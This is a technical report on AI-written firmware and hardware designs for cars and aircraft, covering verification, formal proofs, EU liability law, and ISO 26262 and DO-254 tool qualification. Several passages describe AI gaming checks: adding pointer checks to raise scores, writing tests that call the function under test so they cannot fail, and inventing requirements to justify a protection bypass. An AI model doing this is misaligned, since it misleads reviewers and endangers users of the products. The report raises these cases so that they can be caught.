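- **Compiler optimization.** Suppose another part of the firmware waits in a loop until the driver releases the switch. Unless the programmer has marked the register as `volatile`, the compiler may assume that its value cannot change during the loop, read it once, and wait forever.
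- **Memory.** A small processor may have only a few thousand bytes of working memory. If the program needs more than that, it can overwrite its own data, including the count.

### What an update can undo

Updating firmware is much cheaper than a respin, but it changes only the device's future behavior. For example, Intel's microcode updates for its 13th and 14th generation desktop processors could help prevent damage from excessive voltage but could not repair chips that were already damaged.

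In 2024, owners of these processors reported repeated crashes. Intel examined returned processors and found that an algorithm in the microcode had requested incorrect voltages. High voltage and heat had aged a clock circuit in the processor cores, according to Intel's root-cause statement. The aged processors needed a higher minimum voltage to work reliably.

Intel needed several patches. The first, in June 2024, corrected an algorithm that let the fastest models run too hard at high temperatures. The second, in August, limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts. The third, in September, dealt with high voltages while the processor was idle or lightly loaded, and had no measurable effect on speed in Intel's tests. Intel released a fourth after reports about computers that had run for days under light load.

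None of the patches could reverse the ageing. TechRadar's *Intel admits damage to unstable 14th-gen and 13th-gen CPUs is permanent* describes the August patch as preventing damage rather than repairing it, although an Intel spokesman thought it might make some affected processors a little more stable. Intel did not recall the processors, but it extended the warranty and told owners of unstable processors to contact customer support. Owners whose computers still worked could not easily tell whether the processor had already aged.

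As with Cougar Point, the damage was, strictly speaking, reversible, but only with new hardware. The update corrected the design but did not repair the units that were already damaged.

An update also has to reach the device. Intel distributed its patches through motherboard makers, which each had to add them to their own start-up firmware. Intel warned that this could take several weeks. Owners then had to install the updated firmware.

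Installing a firmware update can disable a device. If the device writes new firmware over the old and loses power halfway, it may have no complete version left to start from. A company can also disable a device by sending it firmware meant for a different version of the hardware. In other cases, the new firmware starts normally but breaks the radio, which leaves the device unable to receive a correction.

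Some devices have no update path. Their firmware may be in permanent memory, they may have no connection that can deliver a new version, or the maker may have closed down or lost the key that signs updates. A firmware error in these devices is as hard to correct as an error in an ASIC, because somebody has to replace the part even if an AI can write the corrected line in seconds.

### How well AI writes vehicle code

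Studies of AI-written vehicle code have mostly used models that were old by the end of 2026, and each measured something narrower than whether the code is safe.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, tested five free chatbots on MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. The rules ban constructs that the language allows but that often lead to mistakes. Umer asked each chatbot once for code to calculate checksums, which reveal errors in transmitted data, and told it to comply fully with MISRA C++. A checking tool then counted the violations:

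| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 |

DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but did not compile. The totals also make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and its checksum code broke a mandatory rule only once. ChatGPT corrected that violation when Umer pointed it out. With one task and one attempt per chatbot, the study can't reliably rank them, but it does show that asking these models for compliant code was not enough to get it.

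Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) tested how generated code behaves instead of whether it follows coding rules. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, they had GPT-4 and five open models write adaptive cruise control and a function that changes lanes to avoid a collision when braking is not enough. They ran each program in a traffic simulator. The lane-change function was tested in seven scenarios. In five, a car cut in and braked, and in two of those the next lane was blocked. The remaining two scenarios checked for needless lane changes. If a program failed, the model received a report and had one chance to correct it.

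In 20 runs per function, GPT-4 produced 11 cruise control programs that passed every test, six of them at the first attempt, but only two successful lane-change programs. The open models together produced four successful cruise control programs and no successful lane-change programs. Corrections could also make the code worse. In one series of 20 corrections to GPT-4's lane-change code, six led to programs that crashed or would not run.

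GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these success rates are a poor guide to newer models. The programs were also written in Python for the concept phase, when engineers are still working out what a function should do. They did not have to finish within a time limit on a car's own processor. The passes after a correction are also weaker evidence, because the model had already received those test failures as feedback.

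Nouri and colleagues also interviewed 11 experts from two carmakers. The experts watched a recorded demonstration of the tool but did not use it. Seven rated it very useful and four useful. All agreed that language models can misunderstand the industry's technical terms. None agreed that AI-written code is needlessly complex, and three disagreed that it is hard to assess. The experts still wanted people to review and test any code meant for production. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested the same families of models on four tasks and catalogued their typical faults for reviewers.

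The most recent of these studies used production code. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested an assistant from Amazon Web Services at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, rewrote 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had already written. Simple pattern-matching checkers then counted violations of rules based on the industry's standards:

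| Who wrote the code | Coding violations per C function | Coding violations per C++ function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with the rules in its prompt | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, also trained on a selection of AUMOVIO's code | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the models write better C than the engineers, even though every model scored higher. The models checked every pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) before using it, and the checkers gave them better scores for it. The engineers often left a check out because another part of the program had already made sure that the pointer was valid. On a small processor, unnecessary checks take up memory and make the timing harder to predict, so a model can improve its score while making the firmware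 worse.

The study did not compile the code or test whether it worked as intended. Nine developers also used the assistant on their own work for two weeks. Only one reported that its code always followed the rules, and five chose "most of the time". When asked which tool they used most, the developers gave four votes to the one that checks code and three each to the tools that write and edit it. Some also ran the checking tool on code written by people. This is encouraging, but the lead is small, and nine volunteers are too few to show what most developers would do.

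### Checks from the source code to the road

*Generating Automotive Code* (Kirchner and Knoll, 2025) describes a sequence of automatic checks for an AI-written cruise control in C++. The code must compile, then pass a style and design check and unit tests before it drives a simulated car. The system withholds the details of failed unit tests so the model can't tailor its code to them. The agents in AIChipBench, though, did much better when they received more detail. A team can get both benefits by giving the agent full reports on some tests and keeping others hidden.

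For firmware that will control a real device, the main checks come in roughly this order.

**Coding rules.** One of the MISRA rules in Umer's study recommends types whose names include their size, such as `uint32_t` for a 32-bit number. An author who followed it would have had to choose a size for the cut-off's counter. The rule doesn't specify which size is right, so a 16-bit type would also comply.

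**Static analysis.** A static analyser checks every path through the code for possible errors without running it. If it is configured for a processor with 16-bit integers, it can report that `count < 100000` is always true. The checkers in the AUMOVIO study matched text patterns and could not follow values through a program, so a company needs a stronger tool to catch this error. Even that tool would not flag a limit of 160,000 ticks, which gives the motor sixteen seconds.

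**Worst-case timing.** Engineers need to know the longest time a piece of code could take on the processor, not the average. Measurements show only the longest time observed, but a timing tool can calculate an upper limit from the machine code and a model of the processor. At 16 million clock cycles a second, the cut-off's timer ticks every 1,600 cycles. Suppose the processor can store only one waiting tick. No tick is lost if another task blocks the timer for at most 1,500 cycles, but if an AI adds checks that raise this to 1,700, two ticks can arrive during the delay and the processor counts only one.

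In **hardware-in-the-loop testing**, the finished firmware runs on the real processor while a test computer imitates the rest of the device. To test the cut-off, the computer would apply the switch signal for eleven seconds and measure when the motor output turns off. It could repeat this with a low battery voltage, or while other tasks keep the processor busy. This would expose the 16-bit counter at once, and probably the lost ticks too. The tests run in real time, so 10,000 presses of eleven seconds would take about 31 hours. The imitation motor will not overheat when the window is frozen, so the team still needs some tests in a real door.

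In a staged update with rollback, a device writes the new firmware beside the old version, checks the maker's digital signature, and starts the new version. If the new version fails to report that it is working, the device returns to the old one. This requires roughly twice the storage. The device must also refuse to return to versions with known security flaws, because attackers could otherwise reinstall them.

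The company can then update a small group of devices first. If 10,000 doors install the update without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% by the rule of three, or 300 doors in a million, assuming the first group is typical. But a device rolls back only when it detects a failure. Firmware with the 16-bit counter would start normally, report that it was working, and stay installed.

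### Proofs for compiled libraries

Formal proof can cover some of what these tests miss. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Firmware often includes such libraries, for example to decompress data or read a file format.

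The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random or altered inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to the machine code for RISC-V processors, so they also cover mistakes that the compiler introduced.

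According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the Rocq proof checker verified about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat that certain inputs could trigger.

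The method also applies to x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program.

These are major results for software libraries, but they do not cover much of what makes firmware difficult. Anthropic's proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Many small devices do not run Linux, and their firmware must respond to timers and to registers that change by themselves. The proofs also do not show that a program meets a deadline.

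The cut-off with the 16-bit counter would pass a proof of this kind. C allows an unsigned number to roll over to zero, so the program would keep running without a crash even as the motor burned out. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that when proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, matches its published standard, and that kind of proof is closer to what a device maker needs. To prove that the cut-off works, someone would have to state the ten-second limit in the specification and include the processor's timer in the model.

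### Connected products under EU law

ISO 26262 applies to cars and DO-254 to aircraft, so neither covers most devices with firmware. A motorized house window that the owner can open by phone could use the same cut-off. In the European Union, two recent laws would apply to the window's manufacturer, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to another device or a network, but exempts cars, certified aviation equipment and medical devices that have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and keep a list of its software components. They must also check that third-party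 components, including open-source libraries, do not weaken its security. They must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

A window maker will therefore usually need a way to update its firmware. But the Act concerns security, and a counter that is too short is a security flaw only if an attacker can exploit it, so a product could meet the Act's requirements and still burn out its motor.

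The new Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including cars and aircraft, and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, provided the claimant shows it is likely.

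A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, if it comes from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A company that ships AI-written firmware therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the AI. The Directive allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. That defence would not help the maker of a window whose motor never stops, because holding down the switch for eleven seconds would have revealed the error.

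## Treating AI as a tool under ISO 26262

RTL and firmware for a car's safety functions normally have to meet ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Functional safety means protection against harm from malfunctions, such as a window motor that never stops. The current edition, from 2018, has no rules specifically for AI-written designs, but its rules for software tools allow a company to use a tool that makes mistakes, provided that later checks reliably catch them.

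Most contracts for car electronics require compliance with ISO 26262, although the standard is not a law and carmakers don't need it to get a vehicle approved for the road, according to ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020). After an accident, a carmaker may also have to prove that it used state-of-the-art methods. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, therefore treats compliance as necessary, though not always enough to make a product safe.

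### From a hazard to a tested requirement

Engineers first list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone. They rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), how often the dangerous situation arises (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three numbers gives the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7.

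For the motor cut-off, a team might choose S3 because a fire in the door could kill someone, E2 because windows freeze only a few times a year, and C2 because most drivers would notice smoke and stop. These numbers add up to 7, so the cut-off gets ASIL A. The ratings are illustrative, and a team that expected most drivers to be trapped would choose C3 and get ASIL B. Automatic braking can reach ASIL D, according to LDRA's *ISO 26262*. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* explains that the standard covers fire and heat only if an electronic malfunction directly causes them, as a missing counter would.

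The team then writes safety requirements, including the ten-second limit, and links each one to the part of the design that meets it and to the tests that check it. The ASIL determines how rigorous this work must be. For software alone, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 methods in the standard. An AI can produce the links in seconds. But a link from the ten-second requirement to a 13-bit counter looks just like a link to a 14-bit one, so somebody still has to check that the design meets the requirement.

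ZVEI describes three kinds of people who confirm the work: reviewers other than the author, auditors who check whether the team followed its process, and a safety assessor who judges the whole safety argument. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the assessor must be from the development team. These rules are designed for human authors and reviewers, so they do not settle whether a second session of the same AI counts as another reviewer. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a company would be unwise to count it as one.

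Part 11 of the standard explains how to apply the other parts to semiconductors, including FPGAs and circuit blocks bought from other companies. It covers both random faults and ways to avoid design errors in HDL, such as simulation. It offers guidance but adds no requirements, and it was written before AI could write large amounts of RTL.

### Why failure-rate targets miss design errors

Part 5 of the standard sets numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation. If a million cars each run for 400 hours a year, the target allows about four such violations a year.

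Engineers calculate these rates from data on how often parts wear out or radiation upsets occur. A design error is systematic and has no comparable rate, so the 13-bit cut-off could meet such a target and still fail in every car. It would probably even score slightly better than the correct version, because it lacks the counter and so has fewer parts that can wear out.

Many safety chips also contain two identical processor cores running in lockstep. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes this as the usual arrangement for ASIL D. Both cores run the same software, one slightly behind the other, and a circuit compares their results. Because the cores are at different points in the program, a voltage dip that disturbs both at once will probably cause different errors, which the comparison will expose. Renesas's RH850 and Arm's Cortex-R52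 work this way, according to *PEEK* (2026).

The delay between the cores does not help detect a design error. Two Pentiums in lockstep would have read the same bad entry from the division table, one slightly later than the other, and produced the same wrong quotient. Lockstep would also miss an AI's mistake in the design of a core. *SafeLS* (2023), which presents an open-source lockstep core, relies on the development process to keep design errors rare and on lockstep to catch random faults. Two differently designed cores could catch some design errors, but separate designers often make the same mistakes, and *PEEK* describes duplicating even one large, complex core as prohibitively expensive.

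### How the standard classifies a tool

The rules for tools are in Clause 11 of Part 8. According to Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, a company first records the tool's identity, configuration, use case and operating environment, the highest ASIL it will serve, and how the company would qualify it. For an AI that writes RTL, the configuration should include the prompts, the sampling settings, and the files and programs the AI can use. Changing the prompt can alter the RTL as much as changing the model version.

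The company then determines the tool impact (TI). Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, gives the two levels:

- TI1 means that a malfunction of the tool could neither put an error into a safety-related design nor cause one to be missed.
- TI2 covers every other case.

An RTL generator is TI2 because it can introduce errors. A simulator is also TI2, but for a different reason. McLellan (2016) points out in *What Is Automotive Tool Confidence Level 1?* that a simulator can't introduce an error into the RTL but can fail to reveal one that is already there.

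The next rating, tool error detection (TD), expresses how confident the company is that something will prevent or detect a malfunction and the wrong output it produces. TD1 is high confidence, TD2 is medium, and TD3 is anything less. Later tests and reviews count, even if they have nothing to do with the tool. Together, the two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
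| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, while TCL2 and TCL3 require it. Tool makers sometimes advertise that a product has "achieved" a certain level, which Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls misleading because the level depends on how a project uses the tool. Siemens describes TCL1 as high confidence and Bagnara describes it as low confidence, but these descriptions are compatible if Siemens means confidence that errors will not get through and Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool itself. In practice, according to Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications*, a company using a tool at TCL1 should not trust it and has to check everything it produces.

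### One AI in three settings

ZVEI classifies a conventional program that generates C code as TCL3 if nobody checks the code and as TCL1 if the team verifies it fully. The same reasoning applies to an AI that writes the RTL for the motor cut-off:

| What happens after the AI writes the RTL | TI | TD | TCL | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers write a golden reference and tests from the approved requirement, and a formal tool compares the RTL with the reference for every input | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | Not needed |
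| Engineers review the RTL and simulate ordinary presses of the switch, but test few unusual cases | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Needed |
| The same AI writes and runs the tests, and nobody else checks the design | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Needed |

The model, its version and its error rate are the same in all three rows. In the first, the comparison with the reference exposes a 13-bit counter. In the second, the error is caught only if a reviewer notices the short register or a test holds the switch long enough. In the third, the AI could misread the requirement in both the design and the tests. It also serves as a verification tool, so the company has to classify it in that role as well.

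ZVEI also allows TCL1 when a team generates the code with two different tools and compares the results, because the two tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. That assumption is hard to defend for two AI models, because programs from different AI agents often fail on the same inputs.

The standard doesn't set a percentage for "high" confidence. Mutation testing can measure what share of planted bugs a company's checks catch, but an assessor still has to decide whether, say, 90% is high enough.

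The classification also leaves out how often the tool makes mistakes. A mature synthesis tool and an error-prone AI can both be TCL1, although more of the AI's errors will get past the same checks. A team should therefore check the AI's work more strictly.

McLellan also notes that the level covers only wrong output from good input, not how the tool handles bad input. The requirement "The motor shall switch off after 10 seconds" could count as bad input because it is ambiguous. If an AI picks the wrong meaning, it has not clearly malfunctioned, so the company has to rely on a review of the requirement instead.

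Adding checks has saved a lot of qualification work for conventional tools. In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe 37 tools for automotive software. Eleven needed qualification at first, but only one did after the team added mostly simple checks, such as reading a log to confirm that a compiler had used the right options. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Checking an AI's RTL is a much larger job, because the AI can make almost any mistake a designer can.

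### The four qualification methods

If the checks are too weak for TCL1, the company has to qualify the tool. The standard offers four methods, listed below. According to a table from the tool maker TASKING, it favours the first two for ASIL A and B, and the last two for a TCL3 tool at ASIL D.

**Confidence from use** requires the company to show that it has already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable cases and under similar conditions. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 consecutive designs without an error, all from one version of the model, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one design in 1,000 is wrong. The provider may well have replaced the model by then, and agents fail too often on large designs to produce such a record. The method is more plausible when a frozen model does a narrow, repetitive job, such as writing thousands of simple register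 blocks.

In an **evaluation of the tool's development**, an assessor compares the supplier's development process with a recognised standard. This can work for the ordinary software around a language model, but the model's behaviour comes largely from its training, and a carmaker that rents access usually can't inspect the training data. Even a well-documented training process would be weak evidence that the model writes correct RTL. Siemens makes a similar criticism of this method for conventional tools, because an audited process does not guarantee that people followed it.

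**Validation.** The company tests the tool on its intended uses and shows either that particular errors do not occur or that something will detect them. Siemens prefers this method because it examines the tool directly. One pass per test is not enough for an AI agent, because it can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Repeating each test many times gives an estimate of the failure rate, but only for the tested tasks, and the next customer's specification may be quite different.

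Making the model repeatable would solve only part of this problem, since a perfectly repeatable model could write the same 13-bit counter every time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tests an AI tool for safety analysis with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which reduce variation. The paper still lists undisclosed differences between runs among the tool's own hazards, along with invented or misapplied safety standards.

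**Development to a safety standard.** The supplier develops the tool under a standard such as ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. Those standards call for a specification that engineers can implement and check step by step, whereas a trained model gets its behaviour from data. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (republished by the Bureau of Indian Standards in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*) sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into Classes II and III, so a language model is a poor candidate for this method. Siemens also notes that ISO 26262 stopped highly recommending this method for TCL2 tools in 2018.

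A general model that its provider often updates can't convincingly meet any of the four tool qualification methods for open-ended RTL design. Validation comes closest, because it can be based on evidence that errors will be detected as well as evidence that they won't occur.

### Assessing the workflow instead

A company can argue that it doesn't need to qualify the model, because the standard classifies a tool by its place in a process. EDA suppliers already work this way. In 2016, Cadence issued TCL1 documentation for flows that combine several of its tools, and the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed it. A reader commenting on Iskande's article similarly argues for checking a tool's output directly, and adds that the people drafting the next IEC 61508 are trying to make this option more explicit.

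For the motor cut-off, the company would fix and record the model version, prompts and settings. Engineers would keep control of the requirement, the golden reference, the final tests and any waivers. The company would then freeze the RTL, check it with separately classified tools, and have an independent assessor review the evidence.

Once the RTL is frozen, it no longer matters much that the AI might write something different if run again, until somebody asks it for a change. The company then has to repeat all the checks.

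The coding assistant that Zinovyeva and colleagues tested at AUMOVIO lets developers start the rule checks themselves, so the AI can't skip them. In most coding agents, the AI decides when to run such checks. But the AUMOVIO assistant also uses the same checks while it writes code, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing tests it has never seen.

The evidence covers only the fixed version, so a model update can invalidate it. Siemens warns that even a slight difference between a certified flow and the one a company uses will void the certification. After an update, the company should at least review the classification and rerun a set of tasks with known answers.

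Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues for assessing workflows on different grounds. When an AI drafts a list of hazards and an engineer reviews it, the engineer may concentrate on what is in the list and overlook what is missing. An incomplete list is not a malfunction in the usual sense, so ordinary tool qualification does not address it. Siddique models how many safety problems an engineer and an AI would find together. On their own, the engineer finds 85% and the AI 65%:

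| Arrangement | Share of safety problems found |
|---|---|
| The AI writes the first analysis and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| The engineer writes the first analysis and the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them. The comparison also assumes that managers cut the engineer's time by 40% only in the first arrangement. With the same cut in the second, Siddique's formula gives about 67%, and the advantage disappears. The model therefore supports protecting the engineer's time at least as much as letting the engineer go first. For the motor cut-off, a team could do both by giving an engineer time to think about frozen windows and repeated presses before showing them the AI's list.

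The workflow argument is sound when the checks are strong and independent of the AI, but such checks are expensive. Validas notes that TCL1 can cost more than qualifying a tool when people have to inspect every output. Validas sells tool qualification, but its point is especially relevant to AI, which can seldom realistically be qualified. Under ISO 26262, a company can save design time with AI but can't expect to save the same share of verification time.

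### AI inside the vehicle

A separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI that runs in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. That network keeps making decisions on the road, while an AI that wrote the motor cut-off plays no part in running the finished chip. Following ISO/PAS 8800 for a pedestrian detector does not show that the AI-written RTL of the chip it runs on is correct.

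TR 5469 makes the same distinction. Its usage levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, and B1 and B2 cover AI used only to develop one. Validas assigns AI to B1 if its code or tests enter the product, and to B2 if it only assists engineers. TR 5469's example classification assumes a model at any of these levels learns only during development. This assumption holds for a frozen model version but not for one that keeps changing while a company relies on it.

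China and the United States are jointly leading a newer project on AI inside vehicles, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026). One of the project's researchers cites a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving. Such a rate makes sense for AI that meets new situations on every trip, but it is of little use for judging a design error such as a short counter.

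### Rules in preparation

The most relevant new document is ISO/IEC 22440, which is meant to turn TR 5469 into a technical specification. Its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* records that the committee registered the project for this part in May 2024. Annex C covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. Slides from a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still list the document as a draft.

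Siddique, who cites a 2026 committee draft, criticises the annex for treating an AI's output as either correct or incorrect and then focusing on whether people can catch the errors. Siddique also thinks it assumes a single workflow, in which an AI generates the work and a person reviews it. The first criticism is less serious for RTL than for hazard analysis, because a golden reference can often establish whether a circuit is correct. The second applies to both, since the three settings for the motor cut-off led to three different levels.

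ISO 26262 is due for a third edition. ISO's project data show that the comment period on a working draft of Part 8 closed on 3 March 2026, and that the draft still covers confidence in software tools. The revision of Part 11, on semiconductors, began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*. Neither record shows whether the new edition will have rules specific to AI design tools.

*Automotive Standards Update*, from the consultancy Omnex, forecasts a second draft of the third edition in late 2026, a draft international standard in late 2027, a final draft in early 2028 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO has not confirmed these dates. They look optimistic, because the ballot on a draft international standard alone takes twelve weeks, and the committee must then deal with the comments. Until the third edition is published, companies will have to apply the 2018 tool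 rules to AI. If ISO keeps the current exemption for systems already in development, some cars designed under the 2018 rules will go on sale after that.

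## AI-written hardware under DO-254

Custom chips and FPGA designs in civil aircraft usually have to meet DO-254, a standard from April 2000 whose European equivalent is ED-80. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certify aircraft, both accept it. Firmware in an aircraft counts as software and follows a different standard, DO-178C. DO-254 has no rules for AI, but it is meant to catch designers' mistakes, and much of it also works on mistakes made by an AI.

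### Confidence from the development process

Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and no test programme is long enough to demonstrate that. Engineers can test a small circuit completely, but for a large one they also need evidence that the team developed it in a disciplined way. The amount of evidence depends on the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for hardware that has no effect on safety.

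Suppose an aircraft maker uses the motor cut-off to protect a motor that moves a wing flap. If a burning motor could bring down the aircraft, the cut-off might be level A. The work would go through these steps:

1. The company plans the project and sends the authority a Plan for Hardware Aspects of Certification, which covers its processes and tools.
2. It writes the requirements, including the ten-second limit, and confirms that they are correct and complete.
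3. It draws up a conceptual design, such as a timer, a switch input and a motor output.
4. It writes the detailed design, which for a digital circuit is the RTL.
5. Tools turn the RTL into a chip or a bitstream.
6. The company gives the factory everything it needs to make identical copies.

Under DO-254, engineers verify the results at each stage and link each requirement to the RTL that implements it and the tests that check it. They also record the exact version of every source file, script, testbench and tool, and keep those versions. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) says the record of tools should help a company rebuild, retest or modify the hardware later. The provider of a rented AI model may withdraw it long before the aircraft retires, but the company can still rebuild the device without the model if it keeps the RTL, rather than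 the prompt, as its source.

At levels A and B, someone other than the author must check the requirements and the design. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) describes independence as protection against errors that arise when the same person or tool both does the work and checks it. By that description, a second session of the model that wrote the RTL is not an independent checker.

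### Guidance with no force of law

The FAA and EASA jointly developed two documents that explain how to apply DO-254, the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), known as AC 20-152A, and EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020). Each describes an acceptable way to meet the binding airworthiness rules, but not the only way. A company that chooses the FAA's document should follow all the parts that apply, unless the FAA accepts a deviation. A company that proposes another method to EASA has to show that the method is equally safe, and EASA decides separately for each product.

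Both documents cover levels A to C, with fewer requirements at C, and divide custom devices into simple and complex. A device is simple only if tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. The five-line cut-off, with one clock and one counter, would probably count as simple. The company could then submit much less paperwork, but it would have to verify every function, which would expose mistakes whether an AI or a person made them.

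A decoder from AIChipBench would be classified as complex, even with a proof, because the FAA's best practices base the classification on what is in the design, not how the company verifies it. An AI could therefore turn a simple device into a complex one by adding unnecessary clocks or state machines.

### What AI-written RTL can satisfy

Several DO-254 requirements are no harder to meet with an AI designer than with a human one, and some are well suited to catching an AI's mistakes.

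| What the guidance asks for | How AI-written RTL fares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RTL that follows written coding standards | Can satisfy it | A rule could require a named constant for the ten-second limit |
| Requirements for abnormal and boundary conditions, at levels A and B | Can satisfy it | Someone has to decide what the cut-off does at power-up, which its specification omits |
| A review of the reports from synthesis and layout tools | Can satisfy it | The synthesis report can show that the 13-bit counter has disappeared |
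| Correct timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing | Can satisfy it with ordinary clocked logic | Thompson's evolved circuit, which faltered at 23.5 °C and 43 °C, would fail |
| A review of every test against its requirement | Strains it | An AI can write 10,000 tests overnight, and each needs a review |

Coding standards are the easiest of these because software can check many of the rules. Louie de Luna of the tool maker Aldec describes a checker for DO-254 projects that covers style, readability, and the handling of clocks and resets. An AI can correct its code until the checker reports no violations. But a checker can only measure signs of readability, such as naming and layout, so code can pass and still be hard to understand.

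AI makes code coverage easy to achieve, but coverage can easily be misused. At levels A and B, companies can use it to show that tests written from the requirements have exercised every part of the RTL. They have to set the coverage criteria in advance, and the FAA suggests counting every statement, branch, condition, and state transition. They then have to analyse and justify every gap. A part of the design that these tests don't reach may perform a function that isn't in the requirements.

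An agent that writes tests to reach the uncovered lines defeats this purpose, because it derives the tests from the code. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example from software in which an AI-written test gets its expected answer by calling the function under test. The test can never fail, but it counts fully towards coverage. The guidance addresses part of this problem by requiring the company to assess a tool as a verification tool if it generates tests and uses coverage to decide when the requirements have been verified.

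### Traceability after the fact

At levels A and B, a company has to review the links between the requirements and the RTL. The review should reveal requirements that nobody implemented and circuitry that no requirement calls for. This works well if designers start from a requirement and write RTL to meet it. If an AI writes the RTL first and adds the links later, it can usually find a plausible requirement for every line.

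The AI could link the test_mode input, which bypasses the cut-off's time limit, to the requirement "The motor runs while the pilot holds the switch", since the bypass does keep the motor running. It could also write a new requirement, "The circuit shall provide a test mode." Every line would then link to a requirement, tests of the new requirement would exercise the bypass, and coverage would be complete.

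A derived requirement is one that comes from the design work rather than from the system above it. Under the guidance, companies should validate these too, with independence at levels A and B. The joint criteria also call for a reason for each new function and the agreement of the people responsible for the system and its safety. Someone at the aircraft maker should therefore ask why a flap motor needs a way to bypass its own protection. This safeguard works only if reviewers treat the AI's derived requirements as proposals they can reject, and it weakens if they receive hundreds at once.

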